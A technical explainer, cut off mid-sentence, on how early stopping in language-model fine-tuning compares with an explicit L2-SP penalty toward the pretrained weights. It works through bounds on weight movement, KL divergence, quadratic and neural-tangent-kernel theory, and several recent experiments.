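# Early stopping in fine-tuning and how it keeps a model near its pretrained weights

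## Fine-tuning, stopping early, and staying near the pretrained model

Early stopping means ending a model's training before the model fits its training data as closely as it could. Practitioners have used it for decades to keep models from learning the quirks of a particular dataset. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large, general dataset, so stopping early also keeps the model near its starting point, because it has had little time to move. A more direct way to keep it there is to add a penalty for moving away. Whether stopping early has the same effect as such a penalty depends partly on what "near" means.

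### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Language models commonly have billions of them. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in the example. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

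Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the direction and steepness with which the loss changes as that weight changes. In the simplest version, each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g from the weights w:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η · g(k)

The multiplier η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random sample, called a batch, which makes the gradient noisy. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With 10,000 examples and batches of 32, an epoch takes 313 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training so that one can go back to it.

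During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which produces the pretrained weights, w0. Fine-tuning starts from w0 and trains the model for a shorter time on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal questions. Sun and Raskutti (2026) report in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* that fine-tuning usually lasts two to five epochs, because longer training brings diminishing returns and may cause overfitting. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. To detect this, practitioners set aside a held-out set (or validation set) of examples that they never use for gradient steps.

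### Two ways to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to train for a fixed length, such as 1,000 steps or three epochs, regardless of the loss. The alternative is to track a measure on held-out data. As Tomasi (2021) explains in *Improving Generalization for Convolutional Neural Networks*, software packages usually have a setting p, called the "patience". Training ends once p epochs pass without an improvement on the held-out set, and the procedure returns the best checkpoint, which is generally not the last. In an example that Tomasi reproduces, the held-out loss reaches its minimum after about 700 iterations, while the training loss keeps falling.

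A budget limits the amount of training directly, whereas a held-out rule limits it only if the held-out measure stops improving. The held-out examples usually come from the new task, so a model can keep improving on that measure while it loses abilities that nobody is checking. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measured such losses by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on chemistry questions and testing it on nine categories of older ability, from coding to refusing harmful requests. When the training settings were chosen by chemistry accuracy alone, the model scored 2.2 percentage points higher in chemistry than when they were chosen by chemistry and the older abilities together, but it lost 7.1 points more on the older abilities. The settings were learning rate and batch size, with the number of epochs fixed at two,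 but a stopping rule based only on the new task has the same defect.

A training budget given in epochs doesn't determine the number of steps, which also depends on the batch size. Two epochs with batches of 16 take eight times as many steps as two epochs with batches of 128. The distance from w0 depends on the number of steps and the learning rate.

### How far the weights can move

Write u(k) for the update at step k before the learning rate multiplies it; in plain gradient descent this is the gradient. After T steps the straight-line distance from w0 cannot exceed the length of the path that the weights took to get there:

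‖w(T) − w0‖ ≤ η(1)·‖u(1)‖ + η(2)·‖u(2)‖ + … + η(T)·‖u(T)‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If no update is longer than some number G and the learning rate is constant, the right-hand side is at most G times ηT. The product t = ηT is the stopping time. If the rate varies between steps, t is the sum of the rates. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, use this sum to measure the amount of training. The idea that stopping confines training to a neighborhood of the starting point is older. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, credits it to work by Bishop and by Sjöberg and Ljung in 1995, and treats ηT as a measure of the model's effective capacity.

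A low learning rate thus limits movement just as a small number of steps does, and halving either one halves t. A decaying rate also reduces t, which is the area under the schedule. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models commonly train with a short warmup followed by a cosine-shaped decline to 10% of the peak rate, and that a straight-line decline to zero works better when the peak is well chosen. The experiments concern pretraining, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. Leaving the warmup aside, the cosine schedule gives 55% of the stopping time that holding the rate at its peak would give, and the straight line to zero gives 50%.

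Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative of it, and the bound is simple for Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It moves the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, after correcting for the averages' starting at zero. Multiplying all the gradients by 100 also multiplies m and √v by 100, so the step size doesn't change. Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced Adam, show that a weight's step is roughly at most the learning rate. The exception is a weight whose gradient has been zero at every step until the current one, when its step can reach about 3.2 times the learning rate at their default settings.

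With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, each weight moves by at most about 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, or half that, 0.005, if the rate declines linearly to zero. These small moves can add up to a large one across the whole model. If a model has a billion weights and each moves by 0.01, the model moves a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √1,000,000,000, which is about 316. If the pretrained weights had a typical size of 0.02, their Euclidean length would be about 632, so the model could move up to about half the length of its pretrained weight vector.

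Training would reach this ceiling only if every weight stepped in the same direction 1,000 times in a row. If each weight took full-sized steps but chose the direction by coin flip, its typical displacement would be about 0.0003, and the total distance would be about 10. The distance in actual training is somewhere around these values. Adam's steps also shrink when successive gradients differ in sign, because positive and negative gradients cancel in m but not in v.

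Rounding can keep the weights even closer to their pretrained values. Some training setups store the weights only in bf16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits, and an update smaller than half the gap between neighboring numbers is lost. Shiromani (2026) calculates in *What a Weight Update Buys* that under Adam, a weight larger than roughly 256 to 512 times the learning rate never moves. At a rate of 0.00001, that means any weight above about 0.003 to 0.005. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-weight model, rounding froze 90% of the weights at a rate of 0.000005. Keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights during training removes the problem. At the two lowest rates Shiromani tried, the same recipe then moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further, so two runs with the same stopping time can end at quite different distances from the pretrained weights.

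Runs with similar limits on training length can still produce different models. When Joshi and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of two at low learning rates, performance on the new task improved slightly but stayed below what two epochs at higher rates achieved. Low rates protected older abilities in most of their comparisons. On a task of choosing the right software tool, a run with a lower rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower than the most accurate run but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that a lower rate also slowed the loss of general skills in models that control robots, which it attributes to the model staying closer to its pretrained weights. However, the models continued to lose general skills, and the robots did worse on unfamiliar versions of the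 new task.

A lower learning rate puts a lower limit on how far the weights can move, but the model can still lose more of an ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-14B-Base after one epoch of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The model's score on a test of instruction following fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5% at 0.00001. Perhaps a model partway into a new style of answering follows instructions worse than one that has completed the change, though these scores do not settle the matter.

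### Measuring a change in behavior

Results like that one are a reason to keep two quantities apart. Parameter distance is how far the weights have moved from w0. Behavioral distance is how much the model's outputs have changed on some chosen set of inputs. The usual measure of the latter is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x:

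KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a pretrained model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the pretrained one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Moving "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it to 0.7 gives 0.082, about four times as much. For a language model, researchers typically compute the divergence between next-token distributions at each position in a text and average them.

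The divergence caused by a weight change of a given size depends heavily on the change's direction. The Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly small weight changes alter the output distribution, makes this exact. Among the publicly released models that Shiromani measured, supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 15% of their Euclidean length. Preference optimization, which is fine-tuning on judgments of which of two answers is better, had moved them by roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, though it changes behavior sharply. Joshi and colleagues hoped that parameter distance would help them predict during training which runs would lose older abilities badly. They tracked it in three norms, in absolute and relative terms, and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not.

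### What stopping is meant to prevent

People stop fine-tuning early for three reasons, and the case for stopping is different for each. One is to limit forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Stopping early would reduce forgetting if it built up gradually as the weights moved away from w0. But Joshi and colleagues observed that in the worst runs forgetting sets in early, and concluded that training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it.

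Another reason to stop early is to avoid overfitting a small dataset. A model with billions of weights can memorize a few thousand examples, and a held-out set from the same source will usually show when the model is mostly memorizing rather than learning. This is the classical use of early stopping, and the one the standard held-out rule suits best.

The remaining harm is copying wrong labels. Some of the answers in a fine-tuning dataset may be mistaken, and a model that fits the dataset perfectly will reproduce the mistakes. Stopping early helps if the model learns the pattern in the correct answers before it memorizes the mistakes. Mistakes that follow a pattern of their own are a harder case, and they are common in weak-to-strong training, where researchers fine-tune a stronger pretrained model on labels produced by a weaker one. They want the strong model to become more accurate than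 its weak supervisor. They score it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is its improvement over the supervisor divided by the improvement that training it on true labels would give.

An explicit penalty can also keep a model near its pretrained weights, w0. The simplest, L2-SP, adds to the loss a term proportional to the squared Euclidean distance from w0. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed it in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They accepted that early-stopped fine-tuning already has an implicit bias toward the pretrained weights, but added the penalty because they found that ordinary fine-tuning drove some weights far from their initial values. Ordinary weight decay, which most training recipes include, would not have helped because it pulls weights toward zero.

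A penalty changes the point where training converges, so the weights can stay near w0 however long training runs. Early stopping leaves that point unchanged and ends training before the weights reach it. For the two to be equivalent, each stopping time would need a penalty strength that leads to the same weights, with shorter training corresponding to a stronger penalty. Even without such a match, the two methods might still produce models that behave alike.

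## Stopping time and penalty strength in a quadratic model

When the loss is quadratic, we can calculate exactly which penalty strength matches which stopping time. A quadratic loss is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at some setting of the weights, w*. Linear regression with squared errors has this kind of loss. The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but it is often approximately so near a minimum.

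The bowl can be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With a suitable choice of axes, moving along one axis does not affect the slope along any other, so each can be studied alone. Along a single axis, the height of the loss above its minimum is

½ · λ · (w − w*)²

The number λ is the curvature. It is high in directions that strongly affect the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples.

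### The two formulas

When the learning rate is tiny, gradient descent approaches a smooth motion called gradient flow. Its speed toward w* is λ times the distance still to go, so that distance shrinks exponentially. By the stopping time t, the weights have covered this fraction of the way from w0 to w*:

1 − exp(−λt)

Now suppose that training runs to convergence, but on the loss plus the L2-SP penalty, (α/2)(w − w0)². The weights come to rest where the pull toward w*, which is λ(w* − w), equals the pull back toward w0, which is α(w − w0). Solving for w gives the fraction

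λ / (λ + α)

Setting α = 1/t brings the two fractions close together. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) showed in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the fraction for early stopping is then between 1 and 1.2985 times the fraction for the penalty. The ratio peaks when λt is about 1.8, where the fractions are 83% and 64%. When λt is small, both fractions are close to λt.

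With t = 10 and α = 0.1, the fractions are:

| Curvature λ | Stopping at t = 10 | Penalty with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

In the flattest direction, the two methods differ by about 5%. In steep directions, early stopping barely restrains the weights. Both methods bring the weights close to w* in the steepest direction, but the penalty leaves 9% of the distance between the pretrained weights and w*, while stopping leaves 0.005%, about 2,000 times less.

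Removing this difference requires a separate value of α for each direction. Ali and colleagues proved that a stopped run exactly minimizes the loss plus a quadratic penalty whose strength along each axis is λ/(exp(λt) − 1). At t = 10, the strength is 0.095 along an axis with curvature λ = 0.01 and 0.00005 along one with λ = 1. The strength falls in every direction as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this penalty to test a method for estimating, from a trained model, the penalty implicit in its training.

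Gradient descent takes finite steps, and after T steps at learning rate η it has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^T of the distance. This is close to the gradient-flow formula if η is well below 1/λ for the largest λ. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 0.004% of the distance remains where λ = 1, compared with 0.005% under gradient flow.

### Which method predicts better

Getting closer to w* does not always improve the model, because w* is the best fit to noisy labels. Ali and colleagues therefore compared the methods by their risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true weights that generated the labels. Their penalized method was ridge regression, which is L2-SP with w0 = 0. The results also hold for a linear model with any other starting point, if one measures the weights from w0 and subtracts the starting model's prediction from each label.

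The risk is the sum of the error from signal the weights miss by stopping short of w* and the error from noise they fit on the way. Stopping at t misses no more of the signal than ridge regression with α = 1/t, because the weights have moved at least as far toward w* in every direction. It fits more noise, but the resulting error is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total risk is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

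This bound holds for every stopping time and for all inputs and true weights. It requires only that the labels be a linear function of the inputs plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the same bound only for risk averaged over true weights that are equally likely to lie in any direction from the starting point. Averaged this way, the risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge regression when each method is at its best setting.

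In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio of the two methods' risks was 1.22 at worst and 1.004 at the best settings. It never exceeded 1.005 when the stopped run and the ridge solution had moved the weights the same Euclidean distance from their starting point.

Stopping is much better than ridge regression in one case that an average over all directions hides. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) drop the average and assume instead that the inputs are well-behaved random draws and that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. The error of a suitably stopped run is then at most a constant times that of ridge regression, though the constant may exceed 1.69. The error of ridge regression, even at the best penalty strength, can be larger than that of the stopped run by a factor that grows with the number of examples,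 n. This happens when the true weights differ from the starting point mainly in steep directions, where a penalty holds the weights back and stopping does not. In one family of such problems, where the i-th largest curvature falls off as 1/i², the error of the stopped run shrinks as n^(−0.89), and that of ridge regression shrinks no faster than n^(−0.8).

If the true weights are equally likely to lie in any direction, the penalty has a slight advantage over early stopping. Stark and Steinberger (2025) prove in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that, in this case, the best stopped run never matches the best ridge regression, except in trivial cases. The bound by Ali and colleagues limits this shortfall to 21%, whereas the disadvantage of ridge regression in the steep case has no such bound. Which case is closer to fine-tuning depends on whether the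 change a new task requires lies mainly in the directions where its loss is steep.

### A Gaussian prior centered on the starting point

In Bayesian statistics, a penalty on the distance from w0 is usually interpreted as a belief, held before seeing any labels, that the right weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on w0. The weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty are then the most probable ones given the data. For L2-SP, the Gaussian is equally wide in every direction, and its variance is proportional to 1/α, with a constant that depends on the noise.

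Stopped gradient descent has the same interpretation. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1996 result by Santos that, in linear regression, a given number of gradient steps leads exactly to the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centered on the starting point. The variance of this prior depends on the direction. For gradient flow, it is (exp(λt) − 1)/λ along an axis with curvature λ. At t = 10, the variance is 10.5 where the curvature is 0.01 and about 22,000 where it is 1, while L2-SP with α = 0.1 has a variance of 10 in both. Stopping is thus equivalent to a prior that holds the weights close to the starting point in flat directions and barely constrains them in steep ones.

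This prior is unusual because its shape depends on the inputs in the dataset and it widens with every step, whereas a prior normally expresses what one thinks before looking at the data. It describes the effect of stopping but doesn't provide an independent reason to stop. It is still useful because, as Ali and colleagues point out, it implies that no other method can have a lower risk for some true weights without having a higher risk for others.

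Grant and colleagues wanted to explain a training method that searches for initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. In their account, those initial weights are the center of a learned prior, and pretrained weights have a similar role in fine-tuning. For nonlinear models, they claim only that the stopped weights are a peak, not necessarily the highest, of some implied probability distribution, and there is no general formula for the prior.

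### Fewer examples than weights

When a linear model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and the loss has zero curvature in some directions. Both formulas give zero in those directions, so the weights do not move along them. Even unlimited training therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to w0. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states this result for losses like squared error. It holds for both full gradients and random batches, and for any learning rate at which training converges.

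Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, for which its output is w1 + w2 and the label is 4. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and ends at (2.5, 1.5). An L2-SP penalty with a strength close to zero leads to the same point. Ordinary weight decay with a strength close to zero leads to (2, 2), the point closest to zero that fits the example exactly.

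The fit closest to the pretrained weights can still change the model's output on other inputs. If the output on an input from an older task is w1, fitting the new example changes it from 1 to 2.5. Stopping halfway would limit that change to 0.75, but the output on the new example would then be 2.5 instead of 4. L2-SP has exactly the same tradeoff, because the loss curves in only one direction.

### Sequences of tasks

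Developers often fine-tune a model in several rounds, each starting from the previous round's weights. Recent proofs compare penalties with limits on the number of training steps in a simple version of this, a long sequence of linear regression tasks.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, draw tasks at random from a fixed collection and assume that one set of weights solves all of them perfectly. On each task, the learner either minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from its previous weights, or takes a limited number of gradient steps without a penalty. No method can guarantee that the average loss over the whole collection shrinks faster than 1/k, where k is the number of tasks trained on. Both methods come close to this limit, at (log k)/k, when the penalty strength or number of steps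 is the same for every task. At the settings that achieve this rate, both methods move the weights 1/ln k of the way to the current task's minimum in the steepest direction, or about 14% for 1,000 tasks.

The proof treats learning a whole task as a single gradient step on a substitute loss. In each direction, the curvature of the substitute loss is proportional to the fraction of the distance to the task's minimum that the method covers. The penalty formula gives this fraction for one method and the stopping formula, with finite steps, gives it for the other, so the same analysis applies to both.

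Levinstein and colleagues also show that both methods reach 1/k exactly if the restraint increases from task to task. The learning rate times the number of steps on each task is then the inverse of the corresponding penalty strength, which is again the relation α = 1/t. In a sequence of 99 tasks, the penalty is 50 times as strong on the last task as on the first or, equivalently, the learning rate times the number of steps is one-fiftieth as large.

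They left open whether either kind of restraint was necessary. The best guarantee for training every task to convergence was much weaker, k^(−1/4), but a better proof could have improved it. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove a rate of 1/k for a class of methods that includes full training on each task, and they credit Dereziński and Dong with reaching it first. So restraint is not needed for the best rate when the labels have no noise and the tasks are compatible.

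Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, calculate the exact error for random inputs in high dimensions, allowing noisy labels and true weights that vary from task to task. If there is no noise and the true weights never vary, the best number of steps per task is unlimited. If there is noise, or if the true weights are random draws from one distribution, the best stopping time per task shrinks in proportion to (ln k)/k, where k is the number of tasks. For example, a learning rate tuned on 10 tasks should be multiplied by 0.03 for a sequence of 1,000. The resulting error differs from that of the best L2 penalty by an amount that shrinks as 1/k. This close agreement is expected from the formulas, because such a short stopping time keeps λt small, and the two fractions are nearly equal when λt is small.

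### Where the match fails

Most of these results concern plain gradient descent on a bowl of fixed shape. Fine-tuning usually departs from that in several ways.

Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) show in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* that the matching penalty with momentum is 2/t² rather than 1/t, where t is the time variable in their continuous model. Doubling t therefore divides the matching penalty by four rather than two. With this match, the risk is at most 1.54 times that of ridge regression, a tighter bound than the one for gradient descent without momentum. But momentum can also carry the weights past w* and back, which no L2-SP penalty can do because λ/(λ + α) never exceeds 1. Sheng (2022) finds in *Accelerated Gradient Flow* that early stopping, stability and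 curvature interact in complex ways for two common forms of momentum.

The match is looser for Adam, because its step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Suppose the curvatures are again 1 and 0.01, each belongs to a single weight, and each weight starts one unit from w*. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent has covered 9.5% of the distance in the steep direction and 0.1% in the flat one, while Adam has covered about 10% in both. A penalty with the same effect as Adam would have to be 100 times stronger in the steep direction than in the flat one, whereas the penalty implicit in plain gradient descent is weaker in steep directions. Grant and colleagues give the implied prior for optimizers that rescale the gradient by a fixed matrix, but Adam's rescaling changes at every step. More generally, the implied penalty depends on the optimizer. *Basic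 Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects gradient descent to ridge regression, and mirror descent, a wider family of optimizers, to penalties based on Bregman divergences, which include squared Euclidean distance and KL divergence.

Random batches also affect the error. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues construct regression problems where a single pass with one example per step reaches an error of order (log n)/n, while full-gradient descent cannot do better than n^(−0.2) at any stopping time. On other problems, full-gradient descent is far better.

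The curvature can also change during training. Classification losses, including next-token prediction, flatten as the model becomes confident in the right answers. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove a looser match for every smooth loss that is convex, which rules out separate valleys. With α = 1/t, the stopped and penalized weights lie within 45 degrees of each other as seen from the starting point, and the stopped weights have moved between 0.585 and 3.415 times as far as the penalized weights. In an example with two data points, the distance between the two paths grows without limit, whatever penalty strength is paired with each stopping time. The proven gap grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the distance moved, so this failure may not matter in practice.

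A more serious consequence of changing curvature is that the nearest-solution property no longer holds. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, its loss keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum at finite weights. Gradient descent then drives the weights toward infinity in a direction that depends only on the data, so keeping the model near w0 requires early stopping or a penalty.

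Even when the loss is exactly quadratic, the choice of stopping point matters more without a penalty. Where the curvature is 0.01, extending an unpenalized run from t = 10 to t = 20 raises the fraction covered from 0.095 to 0.181. With a penalty of α = 0.1, a converged model stays at 0.091 with further training. Stark and Steinberger prove that when the true weights are equally likely to lie in any direction and the penalty is at least as strong as the optimal ridge regression penalty, every additional step makes the model more accurate, so there is no need to stop early.

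A short fine-tuning run may end long before the penalized model converges, however. By time t, gradient flow on the loss plus the penalty has covered

λ/(λ + α) · (1 − exp(−(λ + α)t))

With λ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and t = 10, this is 0.061, about two-thirds of its value under either restraint alone. With a penalty ten times weaker, it is 0.0906, compared with 0.0952 with no penalty. A penalty much weaker than 1/t therefore has little effect on a run that stops at t.

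## Theory for pretrained neural networks

The formulas for a quadratic loss apply exactly to models whose output is a linear function of their weights. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, a network may behave almost like a linear model around w0, and the match between stopping time and penalty strength would carry over.

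### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(w, x) for a network's output on an input x, and suppose that this output is a single number. For weights near w0,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + ∇f(w0, x) · (w − w0)

Here ∇f(w0, x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it may be a complicated function of x. Fine-tuning this approximation with squared error is therefore linear regression with the slopes as input variables.

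For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output a·b·x. At a = 2, b = 1 and x = 1, the output is 2. If both weights rise by 0.1, the output becomes 2.31, and the linear approximation around the starting weights gives 2.30. If both rise by 1, the output becomes 6 and the approximation gives 5. The second move is ten times as long as the first, and the error is a hundred times as large, at 1 instead of 0.01.

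The neural tangent kernel measures how training on one input affects the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w0, x) · ∇f(w0, x′)

A small gradient step on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). The kernel values for N fine-tuning examples form an N × N matrix. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the eigenvalues of this matrix divided by N equal the curvatures λ of the quadratic model. Stopping early therefore leaves label patterns with small eigenvalues mostly unlearned.

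All this assumes that the slopes stay the same during training. In the two-weight network, K(1, 1) is a² + b², which starts at 5 and is 5.62 after the short move and 13 after the long one. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in an infinitely wide network with random starting weights (recounted in Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*). In a wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each needs to move only a little. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which are not random, so it needs a separate proof.

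### A stopping rule for attention networks

Sun and Raskutti give such a proof for networks with attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. If a wide enough network starts from random weights, pretraining moves them by a total of at most a constant divided by the square root of the width. The slopes change slowly over that distance. Fine-tuning moves the weights a similarly short distance, so the kernel stays nearly constant. The fine-tuned network therefore differs from its linear approximation by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

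The error of the stopped network then has three parts: signal it has not yet learned, noise it has fitted, and an extra error from the slow drift of the kernel. Up to a certain latest time, the signal and noise parts together are at most a constant divided by t. The drift part grows with training. The rule picks the stopping time that minimizes the sum of these two bounds. In a very wide network the drift hardly matters, and the rule picks the latest time allowed, which is the largest t for which

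√( (1/N) · Σ min(λᵢ, 1/t) ) ≤ C² / (2eσt)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, σ is the noise level in the labels, and e is about 2.718. C measures how far the pretrained function is from the target function. In the linear approximation, it is the length of the smallest weight change that would turn the pretrained function into the target. The rule stops training sooner if the labels are noisier or the pretrained function is closer to the target, and later if there are more examples. Sun and Raskutti suggest that this is why a few epochs are usually enough, since pretrained models start close to the target and longer training accumulates drift.

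With this rule, the squared error on new inputs falls at least as fast as N^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. If the k-th largest eigenvalue decays as k^(−2β), the rate improves to N^(−2β/(2β+1)), which approaches 1/N when β is large. Sun and Raskutti also compare the stopped network to ridge regression on the slopes. They set the penalty strength equal to the stopping time, but it should be the inverse of the stopping time.

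The theorem covers regression with squared error and independent noise that averages to zero, so it does not apply to next-token prediction or to labels that are wrong in a systematic way. It bounds the error on new inputs from the fine-tuning task but not the change in outputs on other inputs, so it does not guarantee that the model avoids forgetting.

The theory's most restrictive condition is that pretraining moves a layer's weights by a Euclidean distance of only about 1/√n, where n is the layer's width. A square layer has n² weights with a typical starting size of 1/√n, so its Euclidean length is about √n, and pretraining changes it by only about one part in n. The kernel after pretraining is therefore almost the same as the random network's kernel. In this theory, pretraining improves the model's starting predictions but hardly improves its features, the properties of the input that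 the network has learned to compute. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that fine-tuning works because pretraining has produced useful features.

Malladi and colleagues avoid this condition by assuming that an infinitely wide pretrained network would already solve the new task perfectly if the task were phrased suitably, which leaves little for fine-tuning to change. Sun and Raskutti don't need that assumption, but only because their own assumption keeps the pretrained weights so close to random ones.

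### The GPT-Neo experiments

The stopping rule requires σ and C, which nobody knows in practice. Sun and Raskutti therefore used a held-out set to decide when to stop their runs, and tested a different prediction, that tasks whose eigenvalues fall off faster need fewer examples. For each of six tasks, they computed the kernel of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 random examples to estimate β. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 2,000 examples. The last column below is calculated from their formula for the rate.

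| Task | β | Predicted reduction in error from four times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (positive or negative) | 0.62 | 2.15-fold |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 0.55 | 2.07-fold |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 0.51 | 2.01-fold |
| SemRel (how related in meaning) | 0.60 | 2.13-fold |
| STS-2012 (how similar in meaning) | 0.58 | 2.10-fold |
| STS-B (how similar in meaning) | 0.54 | 2.05-fold |

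Within both the three classification tasks and the three regression tasks, the model did better where β was higher. On Amazon reviews it came close to its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples, while on RTE it improved most slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy.

This is weak support for the theory. A random ranking would match in both groups one time in 36, and the margins of error for SemRel and STS-2012 overlap. The predicted rates are also nearly identical, and a 7% difference between Amazon reviews and RTE can't explain such different learning curves. A more likely reason is that the pretrained model was already much closer to classifying reviews than to judging implications, which would affect C rather than β.

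### Which distances matter

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) show in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* that, even for linear models, the success of fine-tuning depends only partly on how close the new task's weights are to the pretrained weights w0. They assume that pretraining has found exactly the right weights for an old task, that the new task's labels contain no noise, and that training uses fewer examples than weights and continues until the loss is zero.

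Such training ends at the weights closest to w0 that fit the training data perfectly, so the remaining error comes entirely from directions in which the weights did not move. A difference between the old and new tasks adds error only if it lies in those directions, in proportion to how much new inputs vary along them.

In a simulation with 1,000 weights, Shachaf and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.3 in the other 950. They compared two starting points at the same Euclidean distance from the right weights, one wrong only in the 50 high-variance directions and the other wrong in the remaining 950. With very few examples, the first had the higher error. But a moderate number of examples was enough to correct 50 directions, and its error reached zero well before there were 1,000 examples. The second did worse once examples were plentiful.

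Distance still helps predict accuracy. On pairs of handwritten-digit classification tasks with 10 fine-tuning examples, the squared distance between the tasks' weights explained 69% of the variation in accuracy, and a bound that accounts for direction explained 86%. With 30 examples, the figures were 62% and 69%.

Adding layers changes which solution training finds, even if every layer is linear. Suppose the pretrained model multiplies two inputs by (1, 1), the right multipliers for the new task are (3, 3), and the only training example involves just the first input. A single-layer model ends at (3, 1), the perfect fit closest to the pretrained multipliers. Shachaf and colleagues prove a formula that puts a two-layer model at about (3, 1.54), a three-layer model at (3, 1.84), and the limit for very deep models at (3, 3). The deeper models move further from the pretrained function than fitting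 the example requires, which helps here because the new task differs from the old one only in scale. The proof requires the layers to start out balanced in size, which near-zero random weights ensure.

These theorems assume noiseless labels and training to convergence, so they don't test early stopping. They do undercut one argument for it, that a model must be better because it ended closer to w0.

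### Selecting among pretrained features

A network can also change its features during fine-tuning, which the linear approximation rules out. *Implicit Regularization of Multi-Task Learning and Finetuning in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Lindsey and Lippl, 2024) studies this in a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each input variable is a feature with its own chain of two weights, and the product of those weights is the feature's coefficient in the output. A second set of chains allows negative coefficients. After pretraining, Lindsey and Lippl reset the second weight in each chain to a small value γ and fine-tune until the loss is zero.

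Of all the coefficients that fit the new examples perfectly, fine-tuning finds those with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient β costs

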